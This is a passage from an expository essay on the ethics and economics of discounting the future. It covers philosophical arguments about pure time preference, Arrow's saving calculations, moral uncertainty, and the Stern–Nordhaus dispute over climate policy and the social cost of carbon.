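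The researchers worried that people were picking the equal split automatically, so they replaced it with a policy that saved 1, 2 and 3 million lives in successive generations. The share favouring their own generation rose to 23%, but 51% chose the new policy. When the question was about preventing floods, roughly three in ten favoured their own generation. The phrase "your grandchildren's generation" probably makes people think of their families, unlike "100 years from now". The surveys don't support any particular figure for δ, and even a clear majority wouldn't establish that its view was right.

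### The argument for counting everyone equally

Most moral philosophers who have written about pure time preference between generations reject it. Henry Sidgwick did so in the nineteenth century, and Frank Ramsey, John Rawls, Derek Parfit and John Broome later agreed with him, though they disagreed about much else in ethics. Their case comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If two people would benefit equally, a public decision should count their benefits equally unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
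2. The date at which a person lives is not a morally relevant difference.
3. So a public decision should count equal benefits equally, whenever people receive them.

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) links the first premise to a principle philosophers call universalizability. A moral judgement may treat two people differently because one is poorer or more seriously ill, but not merely because of who they are. Governments already follow a similar principle when they compare costs and benefits among people alive today.

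For the second premise, the philosopher Simon Caney argues that being born later does not make a person less deserving or her needs less pressing. Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It is hard to see why that wound should matter less than one suffered tomorrow, yet a δ of 1.5% would give it only 22% of the weight.

Under this conclusion, δ is zero for decisions about other people, but the rest of the Ramsey rule is unchanged. A neutralist (someone who accepts the conclusion) can still discount money for residents in 2100 because they will be richer, but can't discount a broken leg, because it will hurt as much then as it does now.

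The argument also applies to people who are already alive, including the town's current residents. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that a society that discounts later wellbeing also gives less weight to its younger members, because more of their lives lie ahead. At a δ of 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime wellbeing of people over 50 counts for about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's.

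Not everyone finds the second premise obvious. Lloyd imagines a woman trapped in a bunker with two missiles, only one of which she can stop. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd discussed the case with thought she should save the 5,000. Even a slight time preference would support that choice, since any δ above about 0.26% a year favors the 5,000. His evidence is informal, and some people may have suspected that somebody else would disarm the second missile within seventy years, even though Lloyd's description rules this out.

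Ramsey thought that pure time preference "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", and the economist Arthur Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". If they are right, the intuition about the bunker is no better as evidence than the impression that a distant tree is small. Lloyd replies that strangers seventy years from now are about as easy to imagine as strangers today, especially if the two towns are alike. That reply is fair for his case, but it works less well for public decisions about the far future, whose inhabitants are hard to picture.

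### Special ties to nearby generations

Other critics accept that later people have the same moral status but deny that equal status implies equal weight. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. In the same way, people alive now may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. He calls this discounting for kinship. The discount depends on distance in the family tree rather than on time itself, but on average that distance grows with time.

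One of Parfit's two earlier objections was that special ties make no difference when an action would inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they clearly do, since most people think it would be worse to steer a runaway trolley into one's own child than into a stranger. The reply succeeds against Parfit's general claim, but it doesn't justify doing to distant descendants what would be wrong to do to strangers today.

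Parfit's other objection is that weakening kinship can lower the weight of later people only to a limited extent. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, and only this extra concern shrinks as the tie weakens. Suppose someone gives a stranger a weight of 1, her children 5, her grandchildren 3, and the next three generations 2, 1.5 and 1.25. With thirty years between generations, her discount rate falls from 1.7% a year between her children and grandchildren to 0.6% between the last two generations. It will keep falling towards zero, because no descendant can count for less than a stranger.

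Mogensen accepts this limit. He shows that weighting people 500 years from now as though δ were a constant 1.5% would mean valuing one member of the present family above 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive. So kinship can support extra concern for the next few generations, but not the constant rate that governments and economists normally use.

A further difficulty is that most future people are not one's descendants. A rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad now and cutting emissions to help poor people abroad in a century. Both groups are strangers to most of its citizens, so kinship gives them no reason to favour the earlier group.

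Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole can have ties that no individual has. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, but only if they work together. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have reason to favour the next generation, since its members will be their children. The argument could apply to a global climate agreement, but it is less convincing for one country or town whose decisions affect outsiders, because the outsiders' children are not its own.

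Lloyd bases his defence on shared responsibility rather than family ties. A person can have duties only about events she can still influence, and people who live close together in time share more of these events. He argues that sharing this responsibility creates a special obligation, somewhat like the one between friends or fellow citizens. He doesn't think this obligation can be the only source of duty, because with a constant δ there would be some date so distant that saving one person today would outweigh saving a billion then. Like Mogensen, he therefore concludes that the weight given to later people must level off above zero.

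Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing responsibilities is enough to create a special obligation. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would now share a duty to pay reparations to those they had enslaved. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that it would be absurd if this possible shared guilt gave them stronger duties to one another.

Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument depends on who is able to help. In their example, two mine shafts have collapsed, and rescuers can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Miners trapped in B can get help from people in either shaft, while those trapped in A depend on people in A. Beard and Kaczmarek think a rescuer in A should therefore give some priority to the people around her. People alive today are in a similar position to the miners in A, since later generations can help one another but cannot help us.

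The argument assumes that later people will help. If the rescuer in A knew that nobody in B would help, the people trapped in B would need her just as much. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. The argument is also weaker for harms that later people can't undo, such as the extinction of a species. Later residents may be able to repair a dam that the town let decay, but they may not be able to restore its only aquifer if the town lets salt water in.

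### How much neutrality would demand

Another objection is that neutrality would require people alive today to make enormous sacrifices. Ramsey worked out how much a neutral society should save. The amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of consumption, should equal the gap between current wellbeing and the highest wellbeing consumption could ever provide.

Arrow applied this to a simple economy in which saved capital always earns the same return. The value of an extra pound falls with consumption c as c<sup>−η</sup>, and for η above 1 the remaining gap in wellbeing is c<sup>1−η</sup>/(η − 1). Ramsey's condition then becomes

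saving × c<sup>−η</sup> = c<sup>1−η</sup>/(η − 1), so saving = c/(η − 1).

With η = 1.5, the top of the range of estimates Arrow cites, people should save two-thirds of their income, and even more if η is lower. Arrow calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concludes that δ must be positive, tentatively suggesting 1%.

However, a δ of 1% does little to reduce the burden of saving in Arrow's own model. The ideal share of income to save is (1 − δ/α)/η, where α is the return on capital. If α is 5%, a δ of 1% lowers the share from 67% to 53%, and even a δ of 3% leaves it at 27%. The 67% figure is so high largely because the model assumes that capital never becomes less productive as people accumulate more. With diminishing returns, which most economists assume, neutrality would require much less saving. So the calculation is a poor way of choosing δ.

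Parfit's more general reply was that if one generation would have to give up too much, the natural solution is to limit what morality can demand of it. Most people refuse to give two-thirds of their income to strangers abroad, but they don't need to believe that pain matters less in other countries to do so.

Limiting a society's sacrifices and discounting the future can lead to different choices. Suppose the town can bury toxic waste at either of two sites, at the same cost. One will leak in 200 years and poison 100 people, and the other will leak in 300 years and poison 150. With a δ of 1%, the second leak counts the same as about 55 poisonings in 200 years, so the town would choose the second site. A limit on sacrifice gives it no reason to do so, because both sites cost current residents the same.

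Arrow's position is close to Parfit's. He proposes that each generation may give its own wellbeing extra weight but should treat all later generations alike. Each generation then has to guess what the next will do with whatever it inherits. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this situation in 1968. Arrow uses their work to argue that saving can follow the same path as under a constant discount rate, even though no generation discounts the future at a constant rate. If so, we can't tell from a society's saving rate whether its members think later people matter less.

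### Endless futures and the risk of extinction

Neutrality also creates a mathematical problem if the future never ends. Arrow gives the example of an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit it gives up provides a small benefit to every later generation. With no discounting, an infinite number of these small gains outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation should sacrifice more, however much it has already given up.

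Even ranking two endless futures can be impossible. Suppose that in one future, good and bad years alternate forever, starting with a good one. A second future is the same except that its first year is bad, so it is clearly worse. But both contain infinitely many good and bad years, so rearranging the dates could turn either future into the other. If dates don't matter at all, the two futures should be equally good.

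The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed in the 1960s that no complete ranking of endless futures can treat all generations alike, always prefer a future that is better for some generation and worse for none, and be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in wellbeing never make the ranking jump. Discounting avoids this conflict because the weights it gives to successive generations add up to a finite number. That is a good mathematical reason to discount, but it doesn't explain why later people should matter less. Koopmans himself said he had "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations.

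Neutralists can avoid demanding unlimited sacrifice by discounting for the risk of human extinction. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the figure Nicholas Stern adopted for climate policy, it can expect to last about 1,000 more years. Arrow's investor should then weigh her loss against roughly 1,000 years of expected benefits, which may still justify a large sacrifice but not an unlimited one. Neutralists accept this discount because it reflects the chance that nobody will be alive to receive the benefits.

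Discounting for the risk of extinction makes sense only when the decision doesn't change that risk. Repairing a town's dam won't affect the chance of extinction, but a programme to prevent a deadly pandemic might reduce it. Discounting the programme's benefits at a fixed 0.1% would assume that the risk stays the same, even though the programme is meant to reduce it.

Some people go further and think that only those who are already alive matter. On that view, the relevant risk is that of an individual dying, which Beard and Kaczmarek put at about 0.8% a year, and wellbeing has no weight once everyone now living has died. A milder version gives some extra weight to existing people. The economist Partha Dasgupta compares saving someone who will live fifty more happy years with letting her die and creating a new person who will have fifty equally happy years. Many people would save the existing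 person because she exists and would lose something, which is a view about whose wellbeing counts rather than about time.

### Discounting one's own old age

Discounting one's own future is easier to defend than discounting other people's, because the same person gains now and loses later. If a healthy, well-informed woman of 30 travels with money that would have made her more comfortable at 75, nobody else has to give up anything. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), compares a preference like hers to caring about a basketball team. Neither may have any deeper justification, but if satisfying people's preferences is good, both count. He doesn't think this argument can defend discounting between generations, where one person has the preference and another bears the loss.

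Parfit tested how far this tolerance should go by imagining a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has made no factual error and knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much. Most people still think he is irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to care less. If they are right, a preference can be irrational even if it is consistent and well informed.

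Whether the woman of 30 resembles this man depends on whether distance in time is as arbitrary as falling on a Tuesday. Parfit thought there could be a relevant difference, because the woman at 75 may share few of her present memories, plans and values. He argued that it can be rational to care less about one's future as these connections weaken. If she expects to keep 80% of them over the next twenty years, this would support a discount rate of about 1.1% a year. But on this view the rate should depend on how much she expects to change, not on how much time passes. It should jump if she expects a religious conversion and stay near zero through a long stretch in which she changes little.

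Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, accepts that this is roughly the best justification for discounting one's own future, but argues that its standard version fails. That version counts both direct connections, such as remembering last year, and the overlapping chains of connections that link a person to her distant childhood. Ahmed argues that it can support only discounting that others could exploit, for example by offering a series of trades that each look attractive at the time but together leave the person worse off.

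Even if weaker connections to our future selves did make discounting rational, they might make it less of a private matter. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering fifty years later. If the boy's older self is in some ways like another person, then harming him is in some ways like harming someone else. This could justify more interference in private choices, which defenders of private impatience usually oppose.

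There is also a psychological argument that private impatience is a mistake. Lloyd reviews experiments in which people imagined pleasure and pain as less intense the later they would occur. Other studies found that people often pictured their future self much as they pictured somebody else. If a man saves nothing because he underestimates how much poverty will hurt at 75, he is wrong about a fact and would probably want to know. An adviser, human or artificial, could describe life on a small pension in detail and then ask him again whether he wants to save. If he still prefers to spend the money, his choice is harder to dismiss as a mistake.

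On the other hand, complete neutrality about when things happen in one's own life conflicts with an attitude that almost everyone shares. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Almost everyone in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Meghan Sullivan argues in *Time Biases* (2018) that it is irrational to care less about the past, and also irrational to favour the near future over the distant future. Anyone who finds the patient's hope sensible must accept that timing can matter to what a person rationally wants, and needs a reason other than complete neutrality to condemn the woman of 30.

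Even if someone's choice to save little for retirement is irrational, it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her. Competent adults have a right to make many bad decisions about their own lives, such as marrying the wrong person. So an AI that manages individual savings accounts could warn her that her pension will be small and still follow her instructions. That right doesn't extend to letting a shared dam decay, because other people would suffer the consequences of her impatience.

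### Whether to split the difference

Suppose half of the town wants a δ of 0% for decisions about the dam, the other half wants 2%, and the council settles on 1%. Harm in a hundred years then counts 37% as much as the same harm today. If the neutralists are right, the compromise leaves out almost two-thirds of that future harm. If two surveyors disagreed about whether a bridge could hold ten tonnes or twenty, the town would check their calculations, or use the lower figure until it knew more, rather than set the limit at fifteen.

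But if reasonable people can differ about δ, the midpoint may be a fair way to share influence. The patient half would then need a justification for overruling the others beyond declaring them mistaken. An AI that averages everyone's rates in effect treats them all as preferences, while one that always uses zero treats every other rate as an error. Designers who choose either method take a side in a moral dispute, even if they don't mean to.

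The choice partly reflects a disagreement about what moral claims are. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the residents who disagree about δ could be like people who disagree about the bridge, with at least one side wrong. But realism doesn't guarantee a single right answer. Mogensen leaves open whether favouring nearer generations is required or only permitted. If it is only permitted, a range of rates may be acceptable.

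Anti-realists think that moral claims express attitudes, or hold only from some point of view, so they can't say that an impatient resident has missed a fact about how much future people matter. They can still say that she has overlooked what a flood would do, or that she applies a rule to others that she would reject for herself. They can also hold neutral values and try to persuade her to share them. Ramsey seems to have been drawn to both positions. He called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in his 1928 paper, but in a talk to friends at Cambridge he compared his picture of the world to a drawing in perspective and added, "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time."

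So neither theory is enough to determine what the council should do. If the council accepts realism, it may still not know who is right, and if it accepts anti-realism, it still has to decide which attitudes to act on.

A council that doesn't know which view is right could weight each one by its chance of being correct. If it thinks a δ of 0% and a δ of 2% are equally likely to be right, harm in a hundred years counts 57% as much as harm today, compared with 37% at the midpoint rate of 1%. Over long periods, even a small chance that 0% is correct matters a great deal. If the council is 90% confident in 2% and gives 0% the remaining 10%, future harm always counts at least 10% as much as harm today, however distant it is.

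Weighting each view of time preference by how likely it is to be right is different from weighting it by how many residents hold it, though the result looks like a compromise between residents. If nine out of ten residents are impatient, their numbers may entitle them to nine-tenths of the influence, but that doesn't make it 90% likely that impatience is right.

The calculation also depends on how the council compares the two views. The 57% figure comes from assuming that both sides give the same importance to wellbeing today, so that the impatient side gives less to wellbeing in a century. The council could instead assume that they give the same importance to wellbeing in a century, and that the impatient side gives about seven times as much importance to wellbeing today. The average weight on the later harm, relative to the same harm today, would then be 24%. The council cannot determine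 from either view which comparison is correct, so even if it takes its moral uncertainty seriously, it still has to make a choice that the residents could dispute.

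## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over climate policy

In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern concluded that leaving emissions alone would cost the world the equivalent of at least 5% of its income every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more, while preventing the worst of the damage would cost about 1% a year. The best-known objection came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked on climate change since the 1970s and later won a Nobel prize for it. Nordhaus also wanted governments to put a price on carbon, but he thought the price should start low and rise over several decades.

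Much of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus came from discounting, which matters more for climate policy than for almost anything else a government does, because people pay now to cut emissions and most of the benefit comes much later. William Cline, an economist who broadly supported Stern's conclusions, was uneasy that more than 90% of the damage in the Review's monetary estimates fell after 2200.

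### The two sets of numbers

Stern and Nordhaus both used the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, but put different numbers into it. Nordhaus's numbers come from his 2007 article *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which used a version of DICE, his model of the climate and the world economy.

| | Stern Review (2006) | Nordhaus (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
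| Falling value of extra income (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of £1,000 of harm in 100 years | £247 | £4 |

These are summary figures. Stern's team simulated many possible futures, each with its own growth and therefore its own discount rate, and Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows in his model. Still, a sixtyfold gap after a century is enough to explain how two competent economists could recommend such different policies. The gap is far larger by 2200, when £1,000 of harm is worth about £66 today at Stern's rate and 2p at Nordhaus's.

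Pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, though people often describe the dispute as one about pure time preference. Raising Stern's δ alone to 1.5% cuts the value of the £1,000 from £247 to £61. Raising η to 2 as well cuts it to £17, and adding Nordhaus's faster growth cuts it to £4. Each of the three changes divides the value by roughly four. The third change is to a growth forecast and involves no ethical judgment. Part of it reflects a difference in horizon, since Stern's 1.3% is an average over a much longer period.

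### Stern's argument from ethics

Stern took the neutralist view that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, and he accepted only the risk of extinction as a reason to discount it. His δ of 0.1% allows for that risk, so strictly speaking his rate of pure time preference was zero. When a committee of MPs asked him about it in 2008, he replied that he was in good company, naming Ramsey, Keynes, Robert Solow and Amartya Sen.

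A yearly risk of 0.1% means an almost 10% chance that humanity will not survive the next hundred years. That is a guess, and many people will find it gloomy. But replacing it with zero would only raise the value of the £1,000 from £247 to £273, so Stern's conclusions hardly depend on it.

Stern still discounted future money because he expected later people to be richer, so his case doesn't depend on treating them as if they were poor. If incomes grow by 1.3% a year, people in a century will have about 3.7 times today's income. With η = 1, a pound lost by one of them then matters 27% as much as a pound lost today.

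Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, called this treatment of pure time preference unbalanced. They said Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume in which what a person ought to do depends partly on her own relationships. This tradition, which includes Mogensen's discounting for kinship, would allow people to give more weight to generations closer to their own.

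Beckerman and Hepburn also thought this view was probably close to what people around the world believe. The survey evidence is mixed, and the British study by Graham and colleagues found that people showed little favouritism towards their own generation. Discounting for special ties should also level off after a few generations, while most of the damage projected in the Stern Review comes well after that.

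### Nordhaus's argument from saving and investment

Nordhaus started from people's actual behavior. Households and companies choose between spending money and investing it, and the return on capital reflects those choices. He put that return at roughly 5.5% to 6% a year after inflation. In his view, a model of the economy should reproduce it. If it doesn't, people in the model save and invest quite differently from real people, and the model's advice about climate policy won't apply to the real economy.

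The return on capital determines only the total, δ + ηg. With growth of 2%, a modeller can reach 5.5% with δ = 1.5% and η = 2, or with Stern's δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7. When Nordhaus ran DICE with a near-zero δ and an η raised to match market returns, the carbon price was almost the same as his own. He could therefore accept Stern's δ as long as the total matched market returns, which means he was not mainly defending impatience.

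Nordhaus did object to how Stern had chosen the rate of time preference. He thought Stern had taken the position of a planner for the entire world, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", and imposed one ethical theory on billions of people who had not agreed to it. He listed other theories a planner might have picked. One would require each generation to leave at least as much capital as it inherited, counting forests and knowledge as well as factories. Another would require doing the most for the poorest generation, which is the present one if growth continues.

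Nordhaus's most vivid argument is a thought experiment about a "wrinkle" in the climate system. In it, scientists discover that the wrinkle will reduce the world's consumption by 0.1% every year, forever, starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculated that, by Stern's method, people today should make a one-time sacrifice of as much as 56% of a year's consumption to remove it.

The 56% figure follows from η = 1 and δ = 0.1% a year. With η = 1, losing 0.1% of consumption is equally bad for rich and poor, so only δ reduces the weight of later losses. A loss in 2200 still has 82% of the weight of a loss today, and the weights from then on add up to about 820 years at full weight. Losing 0.1% in every year from 2200 on is therefore as bad as many small cuts that total 82% of one year's consumption. A single large cut does more harm than many small ones of the same total size, so a single cut of 56% is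 equally bad.

Almost everyone would find this sacrifice excessive, but it is less clear that δ is the cause. If δ stays at 0.1% and η rises from 1 to 2, the sacrifice falls from 56% to about 0.5%, because people in 2200 would be around twelve times richer and would barely notice the loss. If η stays at 1 and δ rises to 1.5%, it falls to about 0.4%. The wrinkle is therefore a much better objection to Stern's combination of δ and η than to treating generations equally.

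Robert Mendelsohn, a colleague of Nordhaus at Yale, also argued against Stern's rate from the point of view of future people. At that rate, it is worth spending up to £247 now to prevent £1,000 of harm in a century. But he argued that the same £247 invested at 5.5% would grow to about £60,000, which anyone alive in 2106 would prefer to having the harm prevented.

### What market returns leave out

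Mendelsohn's argument works only if someone invests the £247 and no government or heir spends it for the next hundred years. Nobody was proposing such a fund. If people today spend the money on more holidays instead of cutting emissions, future people get the harm and no money. The comparison also assumes that money can make up for the damage. Eric Neumayer and Dieter Helm, two British-based economists, thought the better case for cutting emissions was that people can't manufacture replacements for some natural losses.

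Stern had a more basic objection to using market returns. The people whose saving and borrowing set today's interest rates don't include anyone who will be born in 2080. They mostly plan a few decades ahead, for themselves and their children, and very few investments run for as long as climate policy has to. Market returns are also distorted because they include a coal company's profits but not the damage its emissions do. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, Stern (2013) blamed several "serious analytical errors" in the debate partly on economists overlooking such problems with market information.

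There is also no single market rate, so anyone who wants to follow the market has to choose which rate to use. Government bonds have historically paid much less than shares. Stern's rate of 1.4% was close to the after-inflation return on bonds, while his critics preferred rates nearer to what private companies pay for capital. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that the difference between returns on bonds and shares is larger than any accepted theory can explain, so economists can't easily tell which is the right comparison.

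Even a single, undistorted rate would not be a neutral summary of what people want, because the market weights people's time preferences by their money. A billionaire's decision to save moves interest rates more than a farmer's does. If a town's AI took its discount rate from bond yields, it would give most of the influence to the richest savers in the bond market, many of whom live elsewhere. John Roemer and two co-authors objected instead that Nordhaus treats humanity as one person who lives forever and may be as impatient as she likes about her own later years, when in reality one generation would be impatient at another's expense.

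Nordhaus had a good answer to some of this. If markets undervalue the future, people are investing too little in everything that lasts, including schools, medical research and roads as well as clean energy, and the remedy would be to invest more in all of them, starting with whatever has the highest return. It would be odd to accept a return of 1.4% on cutting emissions while turning down 5.5% on vaccines. Stern's supporters can reply that governments choose policies one at a time, and that failing to build enough schools doesn't excuse a country for also damaging the climate. That reply seems right to me about harm to others, but accepting it means giving up the claim that 1.4% is the correct rate for every public project.

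### Saving rates and the choice of η

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted Stern's δ but criticized his η. He put Stern's values into Arrow's formula for the ideal share of income to save, (1 − δ/α)/η. With a return on capital (α) of 4%, the share is (1 − 0.1/4)/1, or 97.5%. Dasgupta called that "patently absurd". A society that followed Stern's ethics consistently would live on 2.5% of its income to make its descendants very rich.

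Like Arrow's 67%, the number depends heavily on a model without diminishing returns or technological progress. Smith (2009) repeated the calculation with the kind of economy that Stern and Nordhaus had both assumed, and found saving rates of 25% to 32%. Similarly, a rough calculation suggests that if capital earns 30% of national income and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, a society with Stern's values would save about 30% of its income in the long run, and one with Nordhaus's values about 23%. Neither figure is absurd, and some Asian countries have saved more than 30% for decades.

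Dasgupta's complaint about η still applies after this correction. η also describes how much extra income matters to rich and poor people living at the same time. An extra pound is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income if η = 1, and a hundred times as much if η = 2. Dasgupta thought that Stern's value showed too little concern about inequality, and that Stern had dealt with fairness between generations "cavalierly".

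If later people will be richer, caring more about inequality (a higher η) means asking less of people today. Dasgupta's egalitarian correction therefore has the awkward effect of raising the discount rate towards Nordhaus's. Stern's team later conceded that there was a case for a higher η, but added that anyone who adopts one should also support much more redistribution from rich to poor today. Few of the people recommending a higher η for climate policy were doing so. Rich countries give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

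The effect of a higher η also depends on who is harmed. Climate change does the most damage in poor countries. A farmer in Bangladesh in 2080 may well be richer than her grandparents but still poorer than the British and American drivers whose emissions helped flood her fields. If so, a higher η is a reason to cut emissions faster. A model with one average person per generation, like the one behind the Ramsey rule, can't represent this inequality between countries.

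### The risk of catastrophe

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, reviewed Stern's work in the same journal issue as Nordhaus, in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He was sceptical of the low discount rate and thought most mainstream economists would be too. His own starting point was 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 6%. Yet he concluded that Stern might be "right for the wrong reasons".

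One of his reasons was that economists know much less about the proper rate than they usually admit, and that uncertainty about it favours a lower rate for distant outcomes. The other was the small chance of a disaster. The simple Ramsey rule assumes that people will be richer, so it is of little use for futures in which they are desperately poor.

Even a small chance of economic collapse can greatly raise the present value of future benefits. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5% and η of 2, saving people £1,000 in a hundred years is worth £4 now if incomes are certain to grow by 2% a year. If there is instead a 1% chance that incomes fall to a tenth of today's level, and the saving would be made whether or not they do, it is worth £227, which is nearly Stern's figure. This is because an extra pound would do 100 times as much good after a collapse as it does now, so even when multiplied by the 1% chance,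 it does as much good as a pound today, before any discounting for time.

The example is sensitive to how bad the disaster is. If the collapse only halves today's income, the £227 becomes £13. Nobody has good evidence about the probability or depth of such events, so the method replaces one disputed number with two others. Nordhaus replied in 2011 that Weitzman's more extreme conclusions hold only under special conditions, and that society would have time to learn and change course. But if Weitzman is even partly right, spending on climate policy is more like buying insurance than saving, and people with quite different discount rates buy insurance.

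Stern also argued that economists who discount climate damage at a fixed rate assume the damage will be too small to affect how rich people are. He counts the failure to take the possible scale of the damage seriously among the main errors in the debate. If incomes fell by 0.5% a year for a century, the Ramsey rule with Stern's original values would give a discount rate of −0.4%, and £1,000 of harm at the end of that century would be worth £1,490 today. With Nordhaus's values it would be worth £607. The gap between the two valuations would shrink from sixty to one to about two and a half to one.

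### Which parts were about values

Some of the dispute was about facts, including forecasts of growth, the amount of warming, the damage it does and the chance of a collapse. Tol and Yohe (2006) separated these questions from discounting. They thought the Review's very high estimates came from a low discount rate, counting risk twice, and assuming that people's vulnerability to the climate would stay at today's level for two centuries or more. They called the last two substandard analysis, but the discount rate only debatable. Stern's team denied counting risk twice. A reader could settle that by going through the model, and could hope to settle the point about vulnerability by studying how societies have adapted.

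The value of δ is a judgement about how much later people matter, so no study of that kind could settle it. Stern accepted at a symposium at Yale in 2007 that people could reasonably differ about it. The status of η is less clear, because economists use it to represent several things, including how people respond to risk, which researchers can measure, and how much a society ought to care about inequality, which they can't.

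Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about what a model is for. Stern took what economists call a prescriptive approach, using a model to work out what the world ought to do. Nordhaus took a descriptive approach. He presented DICE as a description of how an economy with its existing preferences and inequalities could deal with climate change efficiently. He wrote that he was no more endorsing market returns by using them than a marine biologist endorses the eating habits of fish.

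The comparison with marine biologists is limited because they only describe how fish behave, whereas Nordhaus also called the carbon price from his model optimal and urged governments to adopt something like it. A rate that describes how people behave can't support a recommendation without a further premise, such as that a government should respect its citizens' choices. That principle is respectable, and most of Nordhaus's case depends on it, but it is an ethical principle too. Stern also needed a further argument, because being right about ethics doesn't by itself give an adviser the authority to overrule everyone else.

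In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), members of Stern's team also denied that the case for action rested mainly on adding up the damage in an economic model. They said they had relied first on detailed studies of physical effects, such as droughts, rising seas and extreme weather, and they called economic modelling over centuries "inevitably" simplistic. If that is right, many of the criticisms missed the main argument. However, the losses of 5% to 20% came from that kind of modelling, and they were the figures that newspapers and ministers repeated.

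### What experts recommend

For about a decade, readers had to guess whether Stern or Nordhaus had more support. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked more than 200 economists who had published on discounting what rate governments should use for projects lasting over a century, leaving risk aside. They also asked about each part of the Ramsey rule separately.

| | Mean | Median | Range |
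|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% to 8% |
| Falling value of extra income (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% | −2% to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

The most common answer for δ was zero, which is Stern's position. But a minority gave much higher figures, which pull the mean up to more than twice the median. At the median recommended discount rate of 2%, £1,000 of harm in a century is worth £135 today, about half of Stern's figure and over thirty times Nordhaus's.

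The economists agreed more on which rates were acceptable than on which rate they would choose. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% is inside that range and Nordhaus's 5.5% is well outside it, although the comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus because his figure includes a reward for risk that the survey's instructions excluded. When asked how governments should divide weight between ethics and forecasts of market returns, the economists gave ethics about 60% on average. Most of them therefore rejected the choice between the two that Stern and Nordhaus seemed to offer.

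Most respondents also recommended a different rate from the one implied by their own answers for δ, η and g. They may have been allowing for things the formula leaves out, such as uncertainty or the growing scarcity of unspoiled nature. Some may have picked 2% because it sounded moderate and filled in their other answers afterwards.

A survey of economists might only reflect the habits of economists. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore put similar questions to a smaller group of philosophers. The two groups gave different reasons, but the typical recommendation in both was about 2%, so the resulting emissions cuts were similar too.

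People can arrive at the same discount rate for different reasons. Suppose three advisers all recommend 2%. The first counts everyone equally and expects growth of 2% (δ = 0, η = 1). The second allows a little pure time preference and expects growth of 1.5% (δ = 0.5%, η = 1). The third is more impatient but less concerned about inequality, and expects growth of 2% (δ = 1%, η = 0.5). A fourth might just use the yield on government bonds. They can all sign the same report without settling their moral disagreements, and so could the members of a town council.

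An agreement like this can break when the facts change. If everyone comes to expect growth of only 0.5%, the first three advisers' rates become 0.5%, 1% and 1.25%, and £1,000 of harm in a century is worth £607 to the first and £287 to the third. Agreement on a rate is therefore weaker than agreement on the reasons for it. It is often enough for a decision that must be made this year, but an automated planner that recorded only the agreed 2% would lack the information to revise it.

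### The social cost of carbon since then

The discount rate affects climate policy through the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It is therefore the most worth paying to avoid emitting that tonne. The Stern Review estimated it at $85 if the world did nothing to cut emissions. Nordhaus's 2007 model gave about $8.

Nordhaus's estimate of the social cost of carbon later rose a great deal. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the final version of his DICE model, which puts the cost at about $50 for a tonne emitted in 2020. Under the best policy in that version, the world warms by about 2.6°C by 2100, compared with about 3.5°C in the 2016 version. New discounting, better climate science, higher estimates of damage and cheaper clean energy all contributed to the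 change.

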